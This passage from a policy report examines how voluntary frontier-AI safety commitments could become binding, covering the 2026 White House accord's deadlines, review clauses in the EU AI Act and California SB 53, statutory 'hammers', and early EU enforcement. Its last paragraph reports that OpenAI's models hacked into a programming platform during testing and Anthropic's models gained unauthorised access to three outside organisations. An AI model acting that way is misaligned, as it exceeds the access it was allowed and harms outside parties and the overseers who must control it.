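Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, name the signatories of the White House accord as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. (xAI belongs to SpaceX, which later government statements name instead.) The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, commits each company to four layers of control:

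- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack into systems.
- It will empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- It will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
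- It will give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it, so a company that had done nothing by the end of November was not late. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying on the day of the signing that the accord "sets forth expectations". On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to five deadlines, which Stan lists. The deadlines cover only the early steps of each of the four commitments.

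| Commitment | What the company agreed to do | What still has no date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | When the full controls must be working |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | When it must complete its first check |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must start or finish |
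| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | When it must meet again |

These are all deadlines for performance. They improve on the September text because on 1 January 2027 somebody can ask each company the yes-or-no question of whether it has hired an auditor. But the company doesn't have to volunteer the answer, because the roadmap is the only one of the five items that it has agreed to announce. The roadmap is also a promise to set more dates, which the company will choose.

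The order of the dates is also a problem. The minimum standards are due a month after the auditor is hired, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have no agreed standard to audit against. The board committee aims to meet by the same day in January, before any audit has to be finished, so it could review compliance using only what the company's own staff tell it. The commitment to hold this meeting is also the most weakly worded. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses "aim" for the meeting but "committed" for the minimum standards.

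A deadline for the first audit would fix part of this. If each auditor had to report by 30 June 2027, the board could meet in July with evidence to review, and outsiders could tell whether a company was late even if the findings stayed private.

A company that misses a date still faces no penalty. Existing consumer law might apply to a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but the administration has shown little sign of using it that way. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law.

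The accord also lacks a review that could lead to law. The nearest equivalent is the work of the task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. If the period runs from that day, it ends on 12 February 2027, shortly after the companies' last deadline. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

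This timing would suit a review of the accord well. The task force could publish a finding on whether each company met its five deadlines and recommend a statute if several did not. But its announced subject is the risk from AI, not whether the six companies kept their word, and nobody has to act on its advice. Duball reported that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start", but it sets no date by which anybody must decide on the next step. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

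International declarations from the same autumn are weaker still on dates. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) found no deadlines in it. A signatory can put off its first test indefinitely without breaking its promise. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline, about November 2027, is only a request. No government has promised to meet it, and nothing changes if they all ignore it.

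### Reviews that are already law

Article 112 of the AI Act contains an unusually full timetable of reviews. The Commission carries out all of them. As enacted in 2024, the main ones are:

| When | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| By 2 August 2028, then every three years | Whether voluntary codes of conduct work for AI systems outside the high-risk category |
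| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas of high-risk use, extend the transparency rules or strengthen supervision |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models, and whether further measures, "including binding measures", are needed |
| By 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources |
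| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |

The review of energy standards comes closest to a conversion review, because the Commission must consider whether weaker measures have failed and whether binding ones should replace them. But the Article sets no level of efficiency that would count as failure. The review of voluntary codes is less demanding, since the Commission must evaluate their "impact and effectiveness" but can report that they don't work and propose nothing.

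Article 112 requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", but the Commission decides what is necessary, and Parliament and the Council can reject or rewrite what it proposes. Its only firm duty is therefore to review and report. That duty still has some value, because lawmakers would find it hard to ignore a report of failure from the body that proposes EU laws. But the Commission is an awkward assessor of the AI Office, which is one of its own departments.

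Changes to a law can come from outside its scheduled reviews. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. The ban on the ninth, AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. Lawmakers added it to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed mainly to simplify the Act. Amending a bill already before them was quicker than waiting for the yearly review to produce a proposal.

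California's SB 53 has a narrower but more frequent review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to obey the law. A frontier model is currently one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

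The statute requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to take input from academics, companies, open-source developers and government. The department must also consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply, whether the test could be simpler, and whether an outsider could verify the result. This brief is better than most of those in Article 112 because readers of the department's report can check whether it dealt with each point.

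But the department only sends recommendations to the legislature, which need not vote on them. If the legislature ignores them, the 2025 definitions stay in force. The review also covers who falls under the law but not whether the duties work, so it cannot conclude that safety frameworks need to be stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) stresses that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The first recommendations will be among the earliest of those choices.

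### How often to review

A review interval that suits building regulations may be far too long for AI. The growth of training compute gives a simple way to see this. If compute doubles every D months, then over a gap of G months it grows by a factor of

2^(G/D)

and the largest model passes a threshold set at m times today's largest after

D × log₂(m) months

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used to train the most advanced models. The figure comes from earlier research, which found that training compute had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, or one doubling every five and a half months. The current pace may differ from past growth, so the table also shows slower rates.

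| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in four years | Time to pass a threshold ten times above today's largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times | 20 months |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 40 times | 30 months |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 40 months |

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at ten times the compute of today's largest model, expecting it to catch only a new generation, and schedules a review in two years. If compute doubles every six months, a model passes the threshold after 20 months, and by the review the largest model is at 1.6 times the threshold. If compute doubles only once a year, the review comes 16 months before any model reaches the threshold. A clause should therefore state the growth rate used to set its review date, so that reviewers can bring the next date forward if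 compute grows faster.

Because changing a rule after a review takes time, the evidence behind the rule can become as old as the gap between reviews plus that time. California's department will report each January, and an ordinary California statute passed during the year takes effect the following January. A definition based on evidence from January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 and stay in force until at least January 2029. By then the evidence would be two years old, and the largest training run could have grown sixteenfold even with annual reviews.

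The time it takes to amend a law limits what frequent reviews can achieve. If lawmakers want a threshold never to be more than fourfold out of date, and compute doubles every six months, the gap between reviews and the delay in passing an amendment cannot together exceed 12 months. A legislature that needs a year to pass an amendment would have no time left for a gap between reviews. It would have to set the threshold further ahead of current compute or let a regulator change the number.

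Article 51(3) of the AI Act leaves it to the Commission to adjust the compute threshold for the most demanding duties on general-purpose models. Ansari points out that it includes no automatic formula. The article also has no review date of its own. The Commission must act "when necessary", so if it never considers the question, the threshold stays at the level lawmakers chose in 2024.

Policy documents become outdated, as thresholds do. According to Duball, when Speaker Johnson was asked about legislation in September 2026, he said that the principles in a House task force report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly because the technology had advanced. The task force had published the report 21 months earlier, in December 2024.

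This arithmetic doesn't apply to conduct benchmarks. If the benchmark is whether an auditor has published findings, there is little point in checking it more often than audits take place. Conduct can be reviewed yearly, while a technical threshold may need review every six months. A single review date for the whole commitment will usually be too late for the thresholds or too early for the audits.

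### How the EU's high-risk rules slipped

Dates in a statute are harder to move than dates in a voluntary commitment, but legislatures do move them. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. 高 reported that the AI Omnibus delayed the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

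The trouble began with earlier missed deadlines. The Act relies on technical standards to explain in detail how companies can meet its broad requirements, and the European standards bodies had not finished them on time. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

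Nothing happened automatically when the standards bodies, the Commission or the governments were late, but companies' duties would have begun in August 2026 whether or not anybody was ready. Pressure therefore built up on that date, and companies could reasonably complain that they would have to obey rules nobody had finished explaining. A timetable is less likely to slip if the preparatory deadlines also have consequences. For instance, the Commission could be required to publish temporary specifications by a fixed day if the standards are late. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications when standards fall short, but doesn't require it to.

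In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start date depend on a decision it would issue once standards and other support were available. The rules would apply six months after the decision to systems such as hiring software and 12 months after it to AI inside products. If the Commission issued no decision, or issued it late, the rules would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

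If the Commission had found everything ready on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules for hiring software would have started on 1 September 2027, three months before the latest date. Parliament and the Council removed this mechanism and kept only the latest dates. They wanted legal certainty, because under the Commission's plan a company could have learned only six months ahead when its duties would begin. In exchange, the EU gave up the chance of an earlier start, so companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards arrive early.

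The delay also affects companies it doesn't cover, because they learn to expect more delays. In the previous section's starting example, a company with a review two years away would keep a promise that cost it up to 32.4. If it expects the review to slip by 16 months, as the EU's rules did, the limit falls to 28.2. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also spent money earlier than they needed to, and they may wait longer next time.

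Even so, the legal default made delay somewhat harder. The EU could stop the duties from starting in August 2026 only by passing a new law, in public, before that date. The signatories of the White House accord could postpone their auditor deadline by agreeing on a new one at a meeting.

### Choosing between fixed and movable dates

A fixed date is easy to plan for, and no company can put it off by being slow, but the people who set it have to guess when everyone will be ready. A movable date, tied to an event such as the completion of standards, avoids the guess but gives power to whoever controls the event. Companies send many of the experts who write technical standards. If a duty cannot start until the standards are finished, those companies benefit when disagreement delays them.

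The Commission's proposal dealt with that risk by setting a latest date of December 2027, which slow work on standards could not have postponed. In this respect it was better designed than its critics acknowledged. Its defects were the short notice and the Commission's freedom to issue no decision, in which case the duties could not have started early. Giving every company 12 months' notice and requiring a published finding on readiness every quarter would have met much of the objection while still allowing an earlier start.

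The case for letting dates move is stronger for reviews, because a review imposes no new duty and companies need less time to prepare for it. Events should be able to bring a review forward but never delay it. Under the accord, for instance, the government could set a review for 1 September 2027 but bring it forward if a signatory's model broke into an outside system, holding it within 60 days of the break-in. An unfinished audit would not justify a delay, because the reviewers could record it as unfinished and draw their own conclusion.

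Start dates should be more stable, especially for duties that take time to prepare for. A company can publish a safety framework within a few months of learning that it must, but it may need a year to rebuild its security. If a duty depends on a standard that doesn't exist yet, lawmakers can still fix the date for the parts that don't need the standard. The EU, for example, could have kept August 2026 as the start date for basic record-keeping and postponed only the requirements that companies could not meet without the missing standards.

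## Triggers and what happens by default

A review date guarantees only that somebody looks at a commitment, while a trigger specifies which finding leads to action. In the auditor example, the trigger is a finding that a company released a model without a published audit. Without that trigger, the regulator could report that half the audits were missing and nothing more would have to happen. The clause also needs the date, because audits could otherwise be missing for years before anybody checked.

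An automatic trigger starts the duty unless somebody stops it, while a discretionary trigger leaves somebody to decide whether the duty should start, which can take a very long time. In 1928 the UK Parliament passed a law fixing the date of Easter. It still has no effect, because no government has made the order that would bring it into force.

### How the hazardous waste hammers worked

In 1976 Congress gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste. The first meaningful rules appeared in 1980, and only because a court had ordered them. Corwin (1992) reports in *Congressional Limits on Agency Discretion* that the Reagan administration then rescinded or deferred several requirements, and that the EPA insisted that putting waste in the ground was the best way to deal with it, although a study had found leaks even in state-of-the-art landfills.

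Congress responded with *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*. The law set deadlines for the EPA and attached a default rule, known as a hammer, to some of them. The most important hammers concerned land disposal, which includes landfills, waste ponds and injection wells.

| Deadline | Wastes | Default if the EPA had not acted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | A ban on land disposal, with a later deadline for deep wells |
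| July 1987 | Liquids containing cyanide or toxic metals, and certain other wastes | The same |
| August 1988 | The first third of about 450 remaining wastes | Strict conditions on the use of landfills and ponds |
| June 1989 | The second third | The same conditions |
| May 1990 | All the rest | A ban on land disposal |

The EPA had two ways to prevent a ban. It could find that a method of land disposal was safe, but only if an applicant showed, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that nothing hazardous would escape for as long as the waste remained dangerous. Many observers thought this was almost impossible to show. The EPA could also set a treatment standard for the waste, and companies could then bury whatever met it. In practice, the threat of a ban pushed everyone toward treatment standards.

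The default for 1988 and 1989, known as the soft hammer, was milder. A company could keep using a landfill or pond if the site met the requirements for new facilities, such as double liners, and the company certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. The EPA could also postpone a ban by up to two years if the country lacked safe alternatives, and could give extra time to a company that had signed a contract to build some.

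### What hammers change

Corwin found that the EPA missed well over half of the deadlines that had no hammer, meaning no default that took effect if the agency was late. It met all eight that had one, although Congress's auditors counted one of the eight as missed. The same law also gave the EPA six months to set a treatment standard whenever it listed a new waste as hazardous, but no ban would follow if it was late. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records that the agency missed this requirement and agreed to a timetable after an environmental group sued. The agency and the kind of work were the same as for the deadlines with hammers, so the lack of a hammer probably explains much of the delay.

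Even so, these figures may overstate the effect of hammers. Congress put hammers on the rules it cared about most, and the EPA might have hurried those anyway. An agency can also meet its hammer deadlines by neglecting its other deadlines, which would widen the gap between the two groups of rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) cites a case study in which hammers led an agency to neglect other duties, leave decisions to junior staff and rush some scientific questions. But ordinary deadlines are a weak alternative. According to the same report, agencies miss most of them, and a deadline speeds up a rule by only a few months on average.

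Hammers also change companies' incentives. A company that expects no rule until the agency finishes its work gains from delay, but one that expects a ban if the agency misses its deadline needs it to finish. Corwin cites testimony that the hammers got treatment data from industry faster than the EPA could otherwise have obtained it, though the witness ran a trade association for waste treatment firms, which had an interest in praising the bans. A study of a different hammer supports the point. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules would become final if it missed its deadline. *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill, 1995) found that this considerably strengthened the agency's position against both the food industry and the rest of the executive branch.

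A default can also discourage lawsuits. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. Its strict mortgage standards would have taken effect automatically if a new consumer agency had not written rules in time. Lenders gave the agency detailed evidence, won some changes and did not sue. The law also required the Federal Reserve to limit the fees merchants pay on debit card purchases, but set no default limit. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents, then settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. Merchants sued for a lower cap, and banks knew that if a court threw out the rule, fees would have no limit. A court threw it out in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

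Two examples chosen by a supporter of hammers can't prove that the default caused the difference. Mortgage lenders may have been less willing to fight because they had just helped cause a financial crisis. But Lipton's reasoning applies directly to AI. If a court strikes down a regulator's audit rule and the statute contains no default, the company again has no audit duty. If the statute contains a stricter audit duty that would apply instead, the company has to consider whether winning would leave it worse off.

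The main drawback of a hammer is that Congress has to write the default years in advance. Corwin concluded that the 1984 law controlled the EPA well but produced poor policy, because its rigid terms kept the agency from weighing the costs and risks of different ways of handling waste. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, adds that an agency may miss a deadline through no fault of its own and that Congress may be unable to agree on a detailed default. She would rather have courts enforce ordinary deadlines. A court can order an agency to finish a late review, but it cannot tell the agency what to decide.

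Another difficulty with using a hammer for voluntary commitments is that it takes effect when the agency fails to act, so it can bind companies that kept every promise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the regulator never finishes its review. In the starting example, the most a company would spend on keeping its promise then falls from 32.4 to 22.7. The drop is the same whether a missed review binds every company or none, because in both cases the company's conduct makes no difference. A hammer can, however, make a missed review less likely. If it cuts the chance to 5%, the limit rises to 30.8.

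A default modeled on the soft hammer might be fairer when a review is late. Each company would have to certify that it had published an audit for every model it released, and would face a penalty for lying. Companies that could not certify this would come under the full duty at once, and the others would wait for the regulator to act.

### When a legislature lets its own trigger fire

The legislature that writes an automatic trigger can also remove it. The best-known example is the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. It set a ceiling on the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit too far above the ceiling, automatic spending cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and some other programmes were exempt. The Comptroller General,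 who heads Congress's audit office, calculated the cuts, and the president had to order them.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role because Congress could remove him, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The rest of the Act survived, and Congress voted to confirm the $11.7 billion of cuts already made for that year. In 1987 Congress gave the Comptroller General's role to the president's budget office and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. By 1990 the forecast deficit was large enough to require cuts of more than $80 billion, and Congress replaced the ceilings with a different system. The deficit that year was about $221 billion, against a revised ceiling of $100 billion.

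The measure was also easy to manipulate. The trigger depended on an autumn forecast, so optimistic assumptions could prevent cuts, as could moving a military payday to a different fiscal year. If the deficit later exceeded the forecast, no further cuts followed. An AI trigger based on a company's forecast of its next model's capabilities would have the same weakness.

Congress sometimes lets a trigger take effect. A 2011 budget law threatened automatic cuts if a committee of both parties failed to agree on other savings. The committee failed, and cuts of about $85 billion began in March 2013. Congress had refused to accept cuts of about that size in 1990, but the federal budget had nearly tripled since then, so the 2013 cuts were much easier to bear. The parties also disagreed about what should replace them. When the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave and flights ran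 late, Congress found money within days to end the delays, but it left most of the other cuts in place.

A trigger is most likely to fire when the legislature can accept the result and its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. Sylvester similarly argues that a hammer's default has to be unwelcome enough to make the agency act, but not so unwelcome that Congress would block it. A law that halted every frontier model release after one missed audit would probably fail this test, since Congress would face enormous pressure to suspend it. A law that required the company to admit an auditor chosen by the regulator would be easier to leave in place.

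### The UK's conditions for legislating

In February 2024 the UK government described when it would consider binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers would first have to conclude that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
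- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- the new rules would not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

These are sensible questions to ask before passing a law, and the one about voluntary measures is close to a conduct benchmark. But the government set no date for answering them, did not say what evidence would settle them, and would assess the answers itself. Ministers had promised only to consider legislation, even if every answer favoured it. A company could not tell from the questions whether breaking a commitment would make legislation more likely.

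The government had not publicly applied its conditions when it lost the July 2024 general election to the Labour Party, which had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government said in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to introduce these rules. It gave no date for doing so and published no finding on its predecessor's conditions. By the end of 2025, it had still not introduced a bill to create the rules.

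There is a serious argument for leaving triggers open. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) looked at four AI frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All could change, but none stated what information would prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues do not regard this as necessarily a defect, because AI develops unpredictably and detailed rules cannot cover every possibility. A regulator with discretion could respond to a danger that nobody had thought to list.

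They also warn that regulators often delay decisions until they have enough evidence, by which time acting may cost more or achieve less. In their example, a regulator might need to tighten safety standards based on interim red-teaming results, before the final results arrive. Discretion allows a regulator to act this early but doesn't require it to. A better arrangement would make the decision compulsory but leave open the reasons for it. Under the UK conditions, for instance, Parliament could have required ministers to publish their answers every six months, with a simple reporting duty taking effect if they missed a date.

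### Who makes the finding

A company should supply the evidence about its own conduct, but it has too strong an interest in passing to make the finding itself.

A regulator can demand documents and answer to the public for its decision, but it may not want to act, as Congress discovered with the EPA. Corwin points out that the usual ways of controlling an agency are good for stopping it but bad for making it act. Cutting an idle agency's budget leaves it even less able to work. A regulator that makes the finding therefore needs a deadline and a default, particularly if the next government might appoint people who oppose the rules.

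An outside panel is harder for a minister or a company to pressure, if neither can dismiss its members or withhold their pay. But it may lack the legal power to obtain evidence, and voters cannot remove it if it makes bad decisions. One solution is to divide the work between the panel and the regulator. In the auditor example, the panel would report on whether each audit was published and independent, and the regulator would have 60 days to accept the report or publicly reject it with reasons. If the regulator did neither, the panel's findings would stand.

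### When one company fails

The table shows how much it matters whether one signatory's failure binds only that company or all signatories. It gives the chance that a company comes under the new duty, depending on whether it keeps its own promise, assuming that six companies have signed and each of the other five has an independent 5% chance of failing.

| Rule | If it keeps its promise | If it breaks its promise | Difference |
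|---|---|---|---|
| The duty binds only a company that fails | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| One failure binds everyone | 23% | 100% | 77 points |
| Two failures bind everyone, and one has no effect | 2% | 23% | 20 points |
| One failure binds that company, and two bind everyone | 2% | 100% | 98 points |

A company has more reason to keep its promise when doing so makes a larger difference to its chance of being bound. When one failure binds everyone, a careful company has nearly a one in four chance of being bound anyway. With 16 signatories, as in the 2023 White House commitments, the chance would be 54%. Requiring two failures protects careful companies, but it also lets each company break its promise in the hope that the others will comply.

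The last rule in the table gives almost the same incentive as binding only the company that fails, and it still deals with a wider breakdown. It also gives companies a reason to press a rival to comply after one failure, before a second binds them all. Real failures would not be independent, because competition can lead several companies to drop a promise together. A wider breakdown is therefore more likely than the table suggests, which strengthens the case for a rule that covers everyone.

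### One jump or several steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if it fails. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end, then warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. A regulator whose only penalty is the most severe one will hesitate to use it over a small breach, and companies will know this. Smaller penalties are easier to use, and they make the threat of harsher ones more credible.

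They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, which is more relevant to conversion. It begins with self-regulation, followed by enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the government enforces them. The top two levels are ordinary regulation, first with discretionary penalties and then with mandatory ones. California's SB 53, which makes companies' own safety frameworks enforceable, resembles the second level. A conversion clause could therefore start by making a company's own promises enforceable, and impose uniform rules only if that failed.

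*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes a ladder of this kind in a computer simulation of the AI industry. The simulated regulator's low, medium and high responses begin at incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. Its measures, from mildest to most severe, are a voluntary commitment, a public advisory, compulsory safety disclosure, an audit and a sanction. The thresholds are modelling choices, and the experiments concern the design of model tests, so the simulation offers no evidence that these thresholds or measures would work in practice.

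The simulation illustrates how slowly a regulator can escalate from voluntary commitments to sanctions. In one version, the simulated regulator has to pause after using a measure, for three months after a voluntary commitment and for up to ten months after a sanction. A real regulator that used the first four measures in turn, with the same pauses, would take 21 months to reach a sanction. If the compute used in the largest training run doubled every six months, it would grow about elevenfold in that time.

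The simulated regulator can skip the escalating steps and open an emergency investigation after a critical incident. A real clause needs a similar exception, because gradual steps work best where early failures are small and visible. For most breaches of the auditor promise, the regulator could give 30 days' notice, then appoint an auditor at the company's expense, and then impose the full duty. But if an unaudited model had broken into a hospital's computers, the full duty should apply immediately.

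### What a legislature may leave to somebody else

American courts have long let Congress pass laws that take effect only when an official makes a finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to end the free import of sugar, coffee and some other goods from any country whose duties on American products he found unequal and unreasonable. Congress had already decided what would happen, and the president only had to determine whether the condition was met. A conversion clause modeled on this law would set out the full audit duty and leave an agency to determine whether companies had kept their promise.

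Congress may also let an agency work out the details of a duty if the law gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that Ballotpedia traces to a 1928 case. The Supreme Court has rarely found that a law fails this test. It struck down two delegations in 1935, which Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* describes as broad and unprecedented. In 2025 it applied the test and upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Some justices have wanted a stricter rule. Corwin notes that in 1980 Justice Rehnquist would have struck down part of a workplace safety law because the words "to the extent feasible" gave the agency too little direction. A trigger worded "if voluntary measures prove inadequate" would probably survive today, but it would be safer if the law listed what the agency must consider.

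The Constitution also limits who can operate the trigger. After *Bowsher*, an official whom Congress can remove may advise on whether companies have failed to meet their commitments, but cannot make the finding that brings a duty into force. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, so a government agency would need real power to reject an AI industry panel's decisions.

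Congress also cannot reserve an easy way to stop the duty. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. A clause that makes audits compulsory "unless Congress votes to stop it" is therefore harder to stop than its wording might suggest, because both chambers have to pass a bill, and either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto.

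The EU limits delegation differently. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission add to or change only its non-essential parts, and must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential parts themselves. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling sea borders because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. Parliament and the Council could therefore let the Commission adjust a technical threshold, but they would probably have to decide themselves whether AI companies must undergo audits. The treaty also allows a law to let either of them block the Commission's change on its own, a veto that Congress cannot have.

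## How AI commitments have been made binding so far

Governments have made AI commitments binding in several ways, but no major law on general-purpose AI yet contains a duty that takes effect when companies break a voluntary promise. The EU wrote general duties into law and let companies choose how to meet them. California and New York require large developers to write their own safety rules and follow them. Where no AI law applies, regulators and customers can use older law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers.

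### Legal duties and a voluntary code in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. Article 53 covers providers in general, and Article 55 adds duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by their training compute.

| Article | Whom it binds | Main duties |
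|---|---|---|
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation for regulators; give information to companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack |

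These duties are broad. Article 55, for example, requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The code of practice supplies such details. A signatory promises a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. A company that hasn't signed still has to report, but it can argue about how much delay is undue.

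The idea of a code of practice came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 opposed detailed statutory rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. *Article 56* required the EU's AI Office to have a code ready by 2 May 2025, covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, published three drafts for comment, and finished on 10 July, more than two months late. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules. That gave companies a reason to take part, since they could expect more influence over the code than over the Commission's own rules.

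The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* counts 12 commitments in the code. Ten of them concern safety and security and apply only to models with systemic risk.

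Twenty-six companies signed the EU's AI code of practice in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only one chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer signed. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) quotes a technology trade association as saying the code imposed "a disproportionate burden".

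Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has practical advantages. The AI Office concentrates on whether a signatory is following the code, and may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets its duties in some other adequate way. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned such companies to expect more complex compliance work and possibly closer scrutiny. But following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach of the AI Act.

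### The first months of enforcement

Between August 2025, when the duties began, and the start of enforcement a year later, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. These remain its preferred method. The European Commission explained in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify. It would use its new powers where the dialogues were not enough.

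Enforcement powers under the EU AI Act include having a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, when the duties began, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released later must comply from the day of release.

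On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Every recipient had to answer questions about the general duties, and providers whose models posed systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have signed the code or found another way to comply.

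The European Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and a request is only a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The requests came after OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

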